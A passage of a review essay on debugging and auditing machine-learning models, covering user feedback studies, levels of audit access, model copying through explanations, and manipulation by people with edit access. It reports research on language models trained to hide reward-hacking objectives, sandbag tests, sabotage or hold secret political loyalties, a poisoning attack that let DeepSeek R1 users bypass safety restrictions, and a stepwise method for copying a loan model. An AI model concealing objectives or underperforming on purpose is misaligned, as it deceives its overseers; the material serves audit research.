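Asking people only for the direction of a change can avoid badly chosen weights. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) used this approach for the same two sports. According to Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, naming a word as evidence for hockey raised its weight for hockey by 20% and lowered its weight for baseball by 20%. This worked well, but nobody knows why, or whether another percentage would work better. The gains were also small when the classifier was already fairly good, because there were fewer errors to fix and more correct outputs to break.

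### The order in which people see errors

Nourani and colleagues (2021) found that people who first saw a system succeed came to rely on it too much, while those who first saw it fail underestimated it. If the same happens during debugging, the quality of people's feedback could also depend on the order in which they see the examples.

Pesenti and colleagues tested this in December 2025 with the supposed face classifier described earlier. Participants in the earlier work chose what to inspect and could not correct the system, which is unlike most debugging. This time, participants had six seconds to accept a box around a blurred face or move it to the right place.

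In the first experiment, 359 people judged 40 images each. The boxes they were shown were right 60% of the time in every group, but the share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed constant for the third. The order made almost no difference to the accuracy of people's feedback. The average overlap between their own boxes and the real faces was 76% in the first two groups and 75% in the third.

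The order of the errors had a small effect on how much people agreed with the model. When the model's box was wrong and the face was hard to find, people who had seen most of the errors early ended up with boxes that overlapped with the model's by 19%, compared with 24% in the other two groups. Early failures may have made them slightly more sceptical, but they didn't report trusting the model less. All three groups rated their trust at about 3.1 out of 7.

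The second experiment had 354 participants and two sessions. In the first session, the model was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the group. Participants then waited five seconds while the model supposedly learned from everyone's feedback, and all of them saw the same images in the second session. The groups gave equally accurate feedback, 78% overall, and did not differ in trust or in agreement with the model. People's corrections of wrong boxes varied only between 68% and 70%.

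The difficulty of the images mattered far more than their order. In the first experiment, feedback was 88% accurate for easy images and 62% for difficult ones. The results are reassuring for tasks where people know what the right answer looks like, as they do with faces. The experiments can't rule out stronger order effects when people are unsure what a model should rely on, because early examples could then shape their idea of what is normal.

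### Trust after giving feedback

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether correcting a model makes people trust it more. Smith-Renner and colleagues found an increase in trust with a weak classifier. They ran two experiments, each with 180 people, who reviewed 20 emails about hockey or baseball. In the first, the classifier was trained on 16 emails and was right about 76% of the time. Only some participants saw its three most important words. Some could correct its labels, some could suggest better words, and the rest could do neither.

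With the weak classifier, being able to give feedback increased trust and reduced frustration, while explanations had the opposite effect. The worst combination was an explanation with no way to give feedback. In that group, 73% agreed that using the classifier would frustrate them, compared with 50% of people who had neither. In the second experiment, where the classifier was right about 95% of the time, people were less frustrated overall, but asking them to suggest words without showing an explanation lowered their trust.

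Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, found that people who corrected a face-detection system trusted it less than people who did not interact with it (p < 0.01). Interaction accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. Whether the system became more accurate had no detectable effect on trust, even though people who saw it improve believed it was using their feedback.

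*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), by the same researchers, reports three experiments on tasks with and without an objectively correct answer. When a task had a correct answer, giving feedback again lowered both people's trust in the system and their estimates of its accuracy, whether or not the system had improved.

Attention to errors might explain the conflict, but a lack of correct answers cannot, because an email about hockey also has a correct label. In the study by Smith-Renner and colleagues, everyone had to tell the researchers the correct label for each email, even people who could not give the classifier feedback, so all groups had to notice its mistakes. Where giving feedback is people's only reason to check each output, it may draw their attention to errors they would otherwise miss. Nobody has tested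 this explanation directly.

More trust is also not necessarily good. Smith-Renner and colleagues did not apply the feedback during the experiment, although they told participants that the classifier would learn from it afterwards. Trust therefore rose in a classifier that was wrong about a quarter of the time and had not improved. People who trust a system less after correcting many of its errors may have learned how often it fails. To tell whether trust is justified, a study would have to compare it with the model's actual accuracy after the update.

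### Live results, undo and pooled feedback

EluciDebug already had protections against bad edits. After each change, arrows showed whether the number of correctly filed messages in each folder had risen or fallen, and a grey background marked every message whose predicted topic had just changed. Users could also undo any number of edits.

These features would have helped the owner of the sorter with the Boston messages, though not equally. The count of correct messages includes only those whose true topic is recorded in the system, so it would not reflect damage to messages she has not labelled. The grey background would mark all 15 messages that moved, and checking them would reveal the nine new errors. Checking the moved messages is also a better test than overall accuracy, which fell by only 1.5 points, a drop that is easy to overlook.

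Showing results live is harder when each change requires retraining, which can take hours for a large model. A developer can still test the retrained model before anyone uses it, preferably on examples not used in the debugging, and keep the old version in case the new one is worse. If the update combined feedback from many people, undoing one person's contribution may require retraining without it. That requires a record of who suggested what, which is also useful for security.

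Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend relying on feedback from several people and letting them review it before it changes the model. If four of five workers would keep a word, a majority vote overrides the fifth person's mistake. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* acknowledges that inaccurate or adversarial feedback can undo its gains, and voting offers some protection against both. But how to combine conflicting judgements remains an open problem. Two students' choices for the word-based bird model matched only about half the time, so a third student would often have decided the outcome.

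Pooling does not help when most people share the same mistaken belief. Readers of the hotel reviews might well have agreed that "My" and "family" were irrelevant, and a vote would then have removed words that may be real evidence that a review is fake. Testing on new examples is a better guide than agreement in such cases.

Putting corrections to a vote also conflicts with another of EluciDebug's principles, that a system should always act on its user's feedback. Kulesza and colleagues cite a study of learning thermostats in which people stopped giving feedback when the device seemed to ignore it. A person whose correction is outvoted may also stop, even if the group was right. This matters less for a personal email sorter, where one user's preferences can decide how messages are sorted, than for a medical model that many doctors share.

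## What debugging access lets a person see and change

People using EluciDebug could see how the email sorter weighed each word, change the weights, and use the new version immediately. That is reasonable for a personal mailbox, but one bad edit to a hospital's model could affect every later patient. Many people who need to inspect a model also don't need to change it.

Debugging access is the permission a person receives to inspect, test or edit a model, or to approve changes to it, in order to correct it. The table divides this access into six kinds. The examples are set in an imaginary hospital whose model, like the one in the pneumonia study, lowers a patient's predicted risk of death if they have a history of asthma.

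| Permission | What a person can detect | What a person can correct | Possible misuse | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See outputs | Wrong outputs | One decision, by overruling the model | Searching for inputs that produce a wanted output | A nurse notices a low risk score for a patient with severe asthma |
| See explanations | Reliance on wrong evidence, if the explanation shows it | One decision, with a better idea of the error | Learning the model's rules in order to game or copy it | A doctor sees that asthma lowered the score |
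| Inspect internals and training data | Causes of faults, including rare ones | Nothing in the model that the hospital uses | Copying the model or patients' records | An analyst finds that chronic lung disease lowers the score too |
| Propose a change | Nothing further | The model, if others accept the proposal | Submitting misleading feedback | The doctor asks the team to remove the asthma term |
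| Apply a change | Side effects, by testing the edited model | A version not yet in use | Making an edit that nobody agreed to | An engineer sets the asthma term to zero |
| Approve release | Nothing further | The model in use | Releasing a harmful edit or blocking a repair | The head of patient safety puts the new version on the wards |

These permissions overlap in practice. LIME needs only a model's outputs, so anyone who can query a model freely can produce explanations even without permission to see them. Someone who has copied the model's internals can also edit the copy, although this doesn't change the hospital's own model.

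*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that internal teams at AI companies may see everything, while outside researchers often see only outputs, and that competition is making companies more secretive about their data and designs. But outside researchers and users may notice behaviour that didn't come up in a company's own tests, so the people with the most access don't necessarily find the most faults.

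### The case for letting outsiders look inside

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that outside auditors need more than black-box access, which is access to a model's outputs alone. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output. White-box access covers all of the internals and lets the auditor train the model further. They use the term "outside-the-box access" for access to the training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

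Their main argument is that a model has far too many possible inputs to try them all. Queries can reveal a fault, but no finite number of them can show that the model has none. Suppose a hospital model goes wrong only for patients with one rare pair of conditions. A test without such patients would miss the fault, but a reviewer who can read the model's terms could find the term for that pair.

Outputs can also mislead an auditor. If a filter blocks a model's harmful answers, an auditor who sees only what passes the filter can't test the model without it. A developer who knows the test questions can change the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault. Casper and colleagues add that researchers who inspected widely used training datasets found abusive material that others had overlooked.

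One of their examples concerns a chatbot that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. With black-box access, an auditor can only try many conversations and look for flattery. White-box access also lets the auditor train a classifier to tell from the chatbot's internal activity whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do this, the chatbot probably can't adapt to the user's politics. This would be stronger evidence than many conversations without flattery, but the auditor might have trained a poor classifier. If a classifier succeeds, that would prove little, because the chatbot's internal activity can reflect a user's politics without affecting its responses.

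Casper and colleagues review other research and do not compare auditors with different levels of access, so their paper can't show how many more faults wide access would reveal. They acknowledge that wide access makes leaks more likely, but think developers can reduce the risk to about the level that their own employees pose. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It notes that outputs accurately reflect how a system behaves in practice and that seeing only outputs carries fewer risks, but it does not settle when auditors need more access.

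### Searching a language model for a planted objective

Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). In such a game, one group plants a fault in a model and other people try to find it without knowing what it is. This model's hidden objective was reward hacking, or exploiting weaknesses in how its answers are scored, and its trainers had taught it to conceal this. Four teams with different access searched for the objective. Three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

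The result shows that people can find a deliberately hidden fault in a language model, which the older studies of small classifiers could not show. It is weaker evidence about the effect of access. With only four teams, any difference between them could come from the auditors' skill rather than from what they were allowed to see, and no team could play again once it knew the answer. The game also did not include fault-free models built to provoke false alarms, which Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) included in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*.

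Researchers can have AI agents replay a game as often as they like. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a July 2025 post from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that an agent found the same objective in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Tools for examining the model's internals and searching its training data were key to success, which supports wide access more directly than the human result does. However, the researchers had also used this game to develop the agent. They warn that agents sometimes fail in ways that people don't, such as losing track of a long investigation.

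A larger test was less favourable to internal tools. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an agent 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, and let it make ten guesses at the behaviour at the end of each attempt. With ordinary chat alone, its guesses included the right answer in 35.5% of attempts. Three tools that wrote many varied prompts and collected the responses raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Tools that examined or altered internals helped with some models, but none had as high a success rate as these three. One that steered models toward honesty lowered the rate to 22.3%. The steered models often produced false confessions, which the agent wasted time following up.

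The best tools used only outputs, but they could make a model continue raw text or begin its reply with chosen words, which a chat window doesn't allow. So black-box access varies in how much control it gives. The test had no tool for searching training data, so it doesn't contradict that part of Anthropic's finding.

Some of the agent's failures resemble those of people reading explanations. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. A tool for inspecting the model's internals pointed to features about the input and output formats of such problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, also reports that current tools of this kind have not clearly helped AI auditors. *Would this change your answer?*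 (2026) cautions that results in these games can depend heavily on how researchers planted the behaviour, and may not hold for faults that arise naturally.

Taylor and colleagues ran a game in which a team of three or four people had to decide which of five language models were hiding their true ability on tests. With up to 160 person-hours and access to both outputs and internal activity, the team classified one model correctly and wrongly accused all three honest models. It then had up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models further. This training revealed a deceptive model the team had missed, but the team still classified only two of the five correctly, slightly worse than tossing a coin. Sheshadri and colleagues cite this game as a case where black-box access was insufficient, but the team could examine internals from the start and still did badly.

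Auditors do better when a model hides nothing. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an AI agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company, without wrongly flagging two harmless ones.

Evidence that access helps people find faults is more consistent for training data than for internals. Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that audits of outputs failed to expose models that secretly favoured a politician unless the auditor already knew which politician, whereas checking the training data flagged planted examples. Tests with planted faults may exaggerate this advantage, because researchers usually plant a fault by adding examples of it to the training data, where an auditor can find them. A natural fault may come from thousands of ordinary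 examples, none of which looks wrong by itself.

### An explanation that reveals an age limit

Wide access also has drawbacks, even if nobody can change the model. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, Sokol and Flach (2020) describe some of these for Glass-Box, their system for explaining a model that judges loan applicants. The model is a decision tree, which sorts applicants by a series of yes-or-no tests. Glass-Box tells applicants what would have to be different for the result to change, and takes these conditions directly from the tree. An explanation that says "had you been older than 25" therefore reveals that the tree contains the test "age > 25".

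Suppose the whole tree consists of three tests:

age > 25: approve if the loan is at most €10,000, otherwise reject

age ≤ 25: approve if savings are above €1,000, otherwise reject

A 24-year-old with €500 in savings applies for €5,000, and the model rejects him. He can then copy it as follows.

1. He asks why, and learns that he would have succeeded if he had been older than 25.
2. Glass-Box lets users ask for an explanation that leaves out a particular feature. He asks again without age, and learns that savings above €1,000 would also have been enough.
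3. He enters an invented 30-year-old who has the same savings but wants €15,000. The model rejects her too, and he learns that it would have approved a loan of at most €10,000.
4. He now knows all three limits. An applicant can be above or below each one, which makes eight combinations, and the explanations have given him the result for four. He tries the other four and has an exact copy, provided the tree has no further tests.

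He could have found the age limit from outputs alone by changing the age. If he had tried the middle of the remaining range each time, he would have needed about six attempts for ages up to 80. But he would first have had to guess that age mattered, and then search for the other limits in the same way.

People who know a limit can game the model by changing its inputs without changing what it is supposed to measure. The applicant can falsely claim to be 26 if nobody checks his age. He can also borrow €600 from a friend for a day, which lifts his savings above €1,000 without making him any more likely to repay the loan. A doctor who knew the cut-off for hospital admission might be tempted to record a slightly faster pulse to get a patient a bed.

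The same explanation has legitimate uses. An applicant who actually saves another €600 has done nothing wrong. An applicant who learns that the bank uses an age cutoff of 25 may have grounds to complain of discrimination. Glass-Box could also warn users when a decision depended on a protected attribute such as age. Vaguer wording, such as "slightly older", would make the tree harder to copy but would also make the unfair rule harder to prove.

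### Copying a model and exposing its training data

Some explanations reveal much more than a single score does. A gradient explanation gives the rate at which the output changes with each feature, as the simple pixel method described earlier does for images. In a linear model, these rates are the coefficients, whatever the input, so one explanation lists them all. A person can then find the constant by multiplying each feature by its coefficient and subtracting the total from the score. For a model with 100 features, a person without explanations would need 101 scores to work out the same numbers.

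Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, showed that gradients quickly reveal neural networks too. For one simple type, the number of explanations needed depends on the network's size but not on the number of input features. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that use explanations, reports that a copy of a small network for reading handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient explanations, compared with 1,000 ordinary answers. For two larger image networks, gradients reduced the number of queries about tenfold, though the accuracy target was lower.

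Counting queries exaggerates the difference, because each gradient explanation contains a number for every pixel. The standard digit pictures have 784 pixels, so ten explanations contain at least 7,840 numbers. Explanations still help a great deal when someone can make only a few queries. A copy also lets an attacker prepare attacks in private. Casper and colleagues note that inputs designed to break models with open internals have also broken closed ones. None of these results shows that anyone could copy a current language model from its explanations.

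Explanations can also leak training data, in some cases without any attack. If a method identifies influential training examples, people need to see those examples to judge whether they make sense. A doctor who asks why a model gave a certain grade might then see another patient's x-ray. Removing the name may not hide the patient's identity if they have an unusual combination of conditions. In another review labeled *SoK* (a common label for surveys in computer security), Bhusal, Shin and colleagues (2023) warn that attackers can use explanations to reconstruct large parts of a dataset.

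### Why seeing and changing carry different risks

If the loan applicant learns the age limit and lies about his age, the tree still applies the same rule to everyone else. If a bank employee raises the limit from 25 to 30, the tree applies a different rule to every later applicant aged 26 to 30, including people who never asked for an explanation. The main danger of letting people see a model is therefore that they will use the information elsewhere, while letting them change it mainly risks changing how other people are treated.

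Harm from editing a model is also easier to undo than harm from reading it. The bank can restore the old tree if it kept a copy, although that won't reverse its earlier loan refusals. It can't make the applicant forget the limit, and a hospital can't recall patient records that someone has copied. People can also look for an edit by comparing two versions of the model. Reading a model leaves no trace in it, so the hospital would need a separate record of who looked at what.

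The risks grow when one person has permission both to see how a model works and to change it, because that person can choose an edit that does exactly what they intend, whether to repair the model or manipulate it. But removing the permission to see would not make editing safe. In the email sorter example, the owner's edit did damage because she had not looked at the other messages that mentioned Boston.

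The person who approves a release also needs to see more than overall accuracy. Suppose 50 of a hospital's 10,000 patients have a rare lung disease, and an edit makes the model wrong about all of them. Overall accuracy falls by at most half a percentage point, and an approver who sees only that figure could easily dismiss the drop as chance. The same approver might block a good repair, because removing a spurious correlation can lower accuracy on the available examples, as it did for the newsgroup classifier.

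## When a correction becomes manipulation

The owner of the email sorter was trying to sort her mail properly when she overcorrected the weight for "Boston" and made the sorter less accurate. Someone sharing the mailbox could make the same edit so that she would overlook certain messages. Because both edits would produce the same model, telling a mistaken correction from manipulation requires knowing what each person wanted and what the other people involved had agreed to.

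Manipulation means using debugging access to make a model serve a purpose that the people responsible for it, or the people it affects, have not authorised and would reject. At a bank, the credit department might be responsible for the model, and loan applicants are the people it affects.

| | Uses debugging access? | What the person wants | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Yes | Something that those responsible also want | Overcorrecting the weight for "Boston" |
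| Disagreement over values | Yes | Something that some people involved support and others oppose | Arguing openly that a model should send more patients to hospital, although beds are scarce |
| Outside attack | No | Something that those responsible would reject | Planting harmful text where a developer will collect training data |
| Manipulation | Yes | Something that those responsible or affected would reject | Editing a bank's model to favour friends |

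*AI Integrity*, a report by Banerjee and Aarne (2026), describes a real attack by an outsider. In 2025, a security researcher put malicious text in public code repositories. Those repositories became training data for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, and users could then get around the model's safety restrictions. The researcher did not need the developer's permission. The loan applicant who lied about his age was also an outsider, because he changed an input but not the model.

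The words "or affected by it" are the hardest part of the definition to apply. Without them, nothing executives did to their own company's model would count as manipulation, since they could authorise any change. But the words can't cover everyone who dislikes a result, or every refused loan would count as manipulation. They make sense only if they cover people who reject the purpose itself. A refused applicant can accept a bank's aim of getting its money back, but not the aim of lending first to an employee's friends. Even then, the people affected may disagree, and the definition doesn't specify how many have to object.

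### A loan officer who favours his friends

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a linear model and lets a loan officer correct its coefficients. The model gives self-employed applicants lower scores, and the officer shrinks this penalty so that several self-employed friends can get loans. This is manipulation, because the bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and neither the bank nor the other applicants would accept friendship as a reason for the change. The edit also helps self-employed strangers, so it looks like an ordinary policy change.

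The case is less clear if the officer sincerely believes that the model underrates self-employed people. If he tells the bank about his friends, and the bank checks past repayments before agreeing, the same edit is an ordinary correction. But if he only wanted to help his friends and told nobody, he has manipulated the model, even if the penalty later turns out to have been too large and his edit made the model more accurate. The bank could sensibly keep the edit and discipline the officer. Testing the edited model would show whether the edit did any damage, but not why he made it.

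### A doctor who removes a true pattern

Removing a true pattern from a model is often right, even though it sounds like falsification. In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) present GAM Changer, a tool for editing models made of curves, such as the later pneumonia model. They point out that a dangerous pattern "might accurately reflect real phenomena", as the link between asthma and a lower risk of death did.

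One of the doctors on their team used the tool on a model that predicts whether a child should receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was trained on the records of 26,564 children. Its risk curve was roughly level for body temperatures between 100 and 104°F, except for a small dip above 103°F. The doctor suspected that hospital staff had given these children medicine for the fever and waited to see whether it worked, so any sepsis treatment came too late to be counted. If so, the dip accurately reflected the records, but it could make a feverish child look healthier than they were, so the doctor flattened the curve.

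The doctor's edit was not manipulation, because the model was supposed to identify children who need treatment, and the doctor made the edit during a video call after discussing it with three other researchers. Removing true patterns is also common in other fields. Wang and colleagues interviewed seven data scientists in finance, healthcare and media, and found that people often adjust models to comply with regulations.

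Another doctor might disagree with the edits. The first doctor considered it safe to smooth out dips like these, because a dip might keep a sick child from getting necessary care. But higher risk scores could also lead doctors to treat healthy children unnecessarily. Two doctors who agree on the facts can weigh these harms differently, and neither is manipulating the model if they argue about it openly.

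Suppose instead that a hospital's model has learned that patients admitted at weekends die more often, and a doctor deletes the pattern because it embarrasses the hospital. If the managers don't know, this is clearly manipulation. If the managers asked for the deletion, those responsible have authorised it, so it counts as manipulation only because the patients would reject it.

### An organised group that submits slanted feedback

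Some developers let the public rate a model's answers and use the ratings to update the model. This gives users a small amount of debugging access, since they can propose changes. Banerjee and Aarne warn that people could misuse such ratings to shift a model's behaviour gradually without entering the company's systems.

People can organise to report errors without manipulating the model. If an association of deaf people asks its members to report every bad caption from a speech-recognition model, the developer gets useful information it might otherwise have missed. If the members reported good captions as bad to make a competitor's product look better, that would be manipulation, because the developer asked for honest judgements.

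A harder case to classify is a political group whose members sincerely believe that answers they disagree with are biased, and rate them that way. Together, these ratings can pull the model toward the views of whichever group is best organised. This is closer to a disagreement over values than to manipulation, as long as the members give their own opinions. The developer still has a problem, because the ratings no longer represent its users as a whole.

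Pooling feedback works much better against honest mistakes than against coordination. Suppose five people vote on each proposed change, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly accepting a bad one. If their mistakes are independent, a majority accepts a bad change about 6% of the time. Now suppose two of the five always vote for it. Only one of the other three has to make a mistake, and the chance of that is

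1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

The list of open problems in the survey by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni does not mention people who mislead the system on purpose.

### The security argument

The concern that people could use debugging tools to manipulate models rests on an argument with four premises.

1. An interface that lets people remove a model's reliance on a feature can also let them add it.
2. The interface can't tell what a person is trying to achieve.
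3. People can change a model's outputs without fully understanding the model.
4. Reviewers often miss faults they don't expect.

Therefore, a person with debugging access can manipulate a model without anyone noticing.

The argument is about whether manipulation is possible, not how often it happens. The third premise is not strictly necessary, since an expert could manipulate a model too, but if it holds, many more people might be able to. The argument also assumes that the edited model goes into use, which depends on who can approve its release.

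### Removing and adding reliance on a feature

The first premise is true of tools that let people set values themselves. In EluciDebug, users can raise a word's weight as easily as lower it, and they can add or remove words. GAM Changer lets people drag any part of a curve up or down.

Other tools are more limited. Workers using FIND could switch off features the network had learned but could not create new ones. This limits misuse, but someone who can only remove features can still cancel penalties and bonuses the model has learned. If a linear model takes ten points from applicants with a certain feature, for example, deleting that feature has the same effect as giving each of them ten points.

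The evidence for this premise comes from how people have designed the tools, and from experiments in which users added features in good faith.

### What an interface can know about a person's purpose

The second premise rests on reasoning. Two people who make the same edit for different reasons give the tool the same information. *XMD* (2022), for example, presents a debugging tool for language-processing models. A person gives feedback on an explanation, and the tool automatically updates the model so that its explanations agree with the feedback, whatever the person's reasons.

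People can lie when a tool prompts them to explain an edit. GAM Changer saves a short message with each edit, and the loan officer could falsely write that he was correcting unfair treatment of the self-employed.

Tools can still provide evidence that an edit is odd. GAM Changer shows which characteristics are unusually common among the people an edit affects. Wang and colleagues describe an edit meant for elderly patients that mostly affects women, because women live longer. In the loan officer's case, the display might show that most of the people who benefited had the same trade and lived in the same town. That would give the bank a reason to question him, but it would not prove manipulation, because honest repairs can also help small groups.

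### Changing a model without understanding it

Experiments support the third premise, but only for small changes. In the steering study, for example, one practitioner made a correction to a single image without recognising the fault. Most manipulation requires changing how a model treats many inputs, and a change that works on one input may not work on others.

Wang and colleagues similarly say that edits to neural networks based on post hoc explanations reach only a small part of a model's behaviour and probably have unknown effects. If the bank used a neural network, the officer's edit might fail to help his friends, or might also help thousands of strangers and attract attention.

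This objection is much weaker for readable models. In a model made of separate curves, a change to one curve applies equally to everyone in the same range and leaves the other curves unchanged, so the officer would know exactly what his edit did.

People who only want to cause damage also need less understanding. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which alters it to serve the attacker's goals. But they consider sabotage fairly easy to detect, because developers routinely measure how well their models perform.

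### Reviewers and visible edits

The fourth premise also rests on experiments. In some of them, people who had not been warned about spurious signals did not firmly reject faulty models. Those participants judged finished models, whereas a reviewer who can compare a model before and after an edit has an easier job. But the researchers had not tried to disguise the faults, as a manipulator might. The experiments therefore can't show how often a reviewer would miss a deliberate and harmful edit.

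Lamerton and Roger studied models with deliberately hidden favouritism towards a politician. Knowing what kind of conversation would reveal it did not help auditors who saw only outputs and did not know which politician the model favoured. However, the researchers created the favouritism by training the models on new examples, not by using a debugging tool.

One objection is that people can see edits to a readable model. GAM Changer makes edits easier to see by keeping a copy of the model after each one, with the time and the editor's message. Users can undo any edit, and they must review and confirm all of them before saving the model.

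This protects well against accidents, but the person who confirms the edits is the same person who made them. A second reviewer would also have to judge whether each edit was justified. If a doctor has flattened part of a temperature curve, for example, the reviewer needs to know how hospitals treat fever to tell whether that was right. The sepsis model has 90 features, so there could be many such edits. *GAM Changer* (2021), an earlier paper about the tool, called for research on how to audit and regulate model editing.

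A readable model lets a reviewer see exactly what changed, but it also helps a manipulator aim an edit precisely. With a neural network, the effects of an edit are harder for the manipulator to control, and the edit itself is harder for the reviewer to understand. Someone who defends debugging tools therefore can't claim that edits to the same model are easy to read and that their effects are hard to control.

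### People who could already retrain the model

Another objection, that debugging tools give people no new power, is correct for engineers who can retrain a model. They can already make it favour anyone, with or without an explanation, so a bank that worries about its engineers should not expect to become much safer by taking away their debugging tools.

But many debugging tools are meant to let other people make changes too. Wang and colleagues designed GAM Changer for doctors, lawyers and others who can't write the code to edit a model, and it runs in a web browser. A loan officer who couldn't retrain the bank's model might learn in an afternoon how to move a curve, and the tool also shows him which one to move.

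How much this matters depends on whether the bank uses the edited model. Wider access also helps security, because the additional people can notice manipulation as well as commit it. A doctor who can read a model may recognise an engineer's harmful change that other engineers would accept.

### Untested against people with bad intentions

There seems to be no published experiment in which some participants tried to manipulate a model through a debugging tool while others tried to catch them. The experimental evidence here therefore comes from people who were trying to help or who were inspecting a model that nobody was trying to change.

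When researchers on interactive explanation do consider bad intentions, they tend to suspect whoever provides the explanations. *On Interactive Explanations as Non-Monotonic Reasoning* (2022) considers a malicious explainer that tracks its earlier explanations so it can mislead a user without getting caught. Teso and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate explanations to make people trust an unfair or faulty system. Both concerns are real, but they are the reverse of a user misleading the system.

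An experiment on ill-intentioned debuggers would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could give some participants a harmless secret goal, such as making a film-recommendation model favour one studio, and ask the others only to improve the model. Reviewers would then see edits from both groups and choose which to reject. The share of honest edits they rejected would matter as much as the share of dishonest edits they caught, because rejecting every edit would stop manipulation but also prevent repairs.

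### Misuse of interpretability techniques as a listed risk

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) lists this kind of misuse among the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, such as language models. The catalogue is meant for people who write technical standards and codes of practice. Its entry, "Misuse of interpretability techniques", uses "interpretability" broadly, to include methods for examining the inside of a neural network.

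The entry describes two dangers. First, someone who understands a model's internal components could weaken those that keep it safe, or censor information. This would be manipulation if the person had received access in order to correct the model. Second, knowledge of the internals helps people design inputs that make the model fail. Outsiders who obtained this knowledge could do this too.

The same part of the catalogue also recommends changing a model's internal representations, the technique it warns about, as an experimental safety measure. In its example, a health-information model has learned something false, and the developer finds the components responsible and alters them. Whether altering components is a risk or a remedy again depends on who does it and why.

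The catalogue is weak evidence that such misuse is common or serious. The entry cites one earlier work and no incident, and Gipiškis and colleagues leave readers to judge how likely or severe each risk is. Neighbouring entries cover the risks that people expect too much from explanations and that explanations conceal a model's bias. The studies of users and practitioners provide far more evidence of misplaced confidence than there is yet of misuse.

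### Insiders and secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne write about the most advanced AI systems, especially those that governments use, whose stakes are much higher than those of a biased loan model. The form of subversion they fear most in the long term is a secret loyalty, where a model covertly advances the interests of a particular person or group while appearing to work normally.

Two researchers consider governments the most likely attackers and rate insiders, meaning employees with legitimate access, as "moderately likely". The threat of prosecution deters insiders, but they know a company's systems and where its monitoring has gaps. The two groups also overlap, because a foreign intelligence service may recruit an employee. These ratings are the researchers' judgement and are not based on incident counts. The attack on DeepSeek R1, the real case they cite, came from an outsider.

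Banerjee and Aarne worry particularly about executives, who can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need, and influence the reviews that are supposed to catch them. They cite the frauds at Enron, Theranos and Volkswagen as precedents. Those companies did not insert loyalties into AI models, but the cases show that leaders sometimes use a company's systems dishonestly. Junior engineers pose a different risk, since they work directly with models and training data and attract less attention.

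The law may not clearly cover such insiders. Banerjee and Aarne say that the American law against economic espionage applies when a foreign government is involved. In other cases, prosecutors would probably rely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Banerjee and Aarne know of no court ruling on whether that act covers employees who subvert a model through authorized access. The same question applies to anyone who misuses debugging access, because the employer granted it.

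They expect most attacks to go through training data. They give lower priority to direct changes to a model's parameters because crude tampering makes the model noticeably worse than its earlier saved versions. That is reasonable for crude tampering, but an edit that affects only a rare group of patients might hardly change the overall error. If they are right about training data, some debugging access is more sensitive than it looks, because correcting a model by editing its training examples requires permission to change the data they most want companies to protect.

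### The unauthorised change to Grok's instructions

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions on the social network X. One question came from a baseball podcast asking for a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). xAI said that at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions that the company gives the chatbot in addition to whatever the user types. The change required Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which xAI said violated its policies and values.

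xAI already reviewed changes to the prompt, but its statement, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), said that the process "was circumvented in this incident". The company reversed the change and promised new checks on employees. It did not say what had happened to the people involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised modification for an incident that February, and that Grok's prompts later appeared on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

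If xAI's account is accurate, the incident fits the definition of manipulation. The promise to restrict employees suggests that one who had permission to edit the prompt made the change, and the company rejected the result. The person's motives are unknown, and they may have sincerely believed they were correcting a political bias. Even then, the change would not be an ordinary disagreement over values, because the person avoided the review where others could have objected. However, xAI had an interest in presenting the change as one person's misconduct.

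The person changed written instructions, which required no explanation tool or knowledge of the model's internal components, and the change affected many users at once. The incident therefore supports the objection that people with ordinary editing permission can already manipulate a model.

Users noticed Grok's strange answers within hours because it gave them to people who had asked about something else, so this incident is not evidence that manipulation goes unnoticed. A change that affected only questions about South Africa might have lasted much longer. Public incidents are also limited to those somebody noticed, so we can't tell from them how many others there have been.

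## Safeguards against misuse of debugging access

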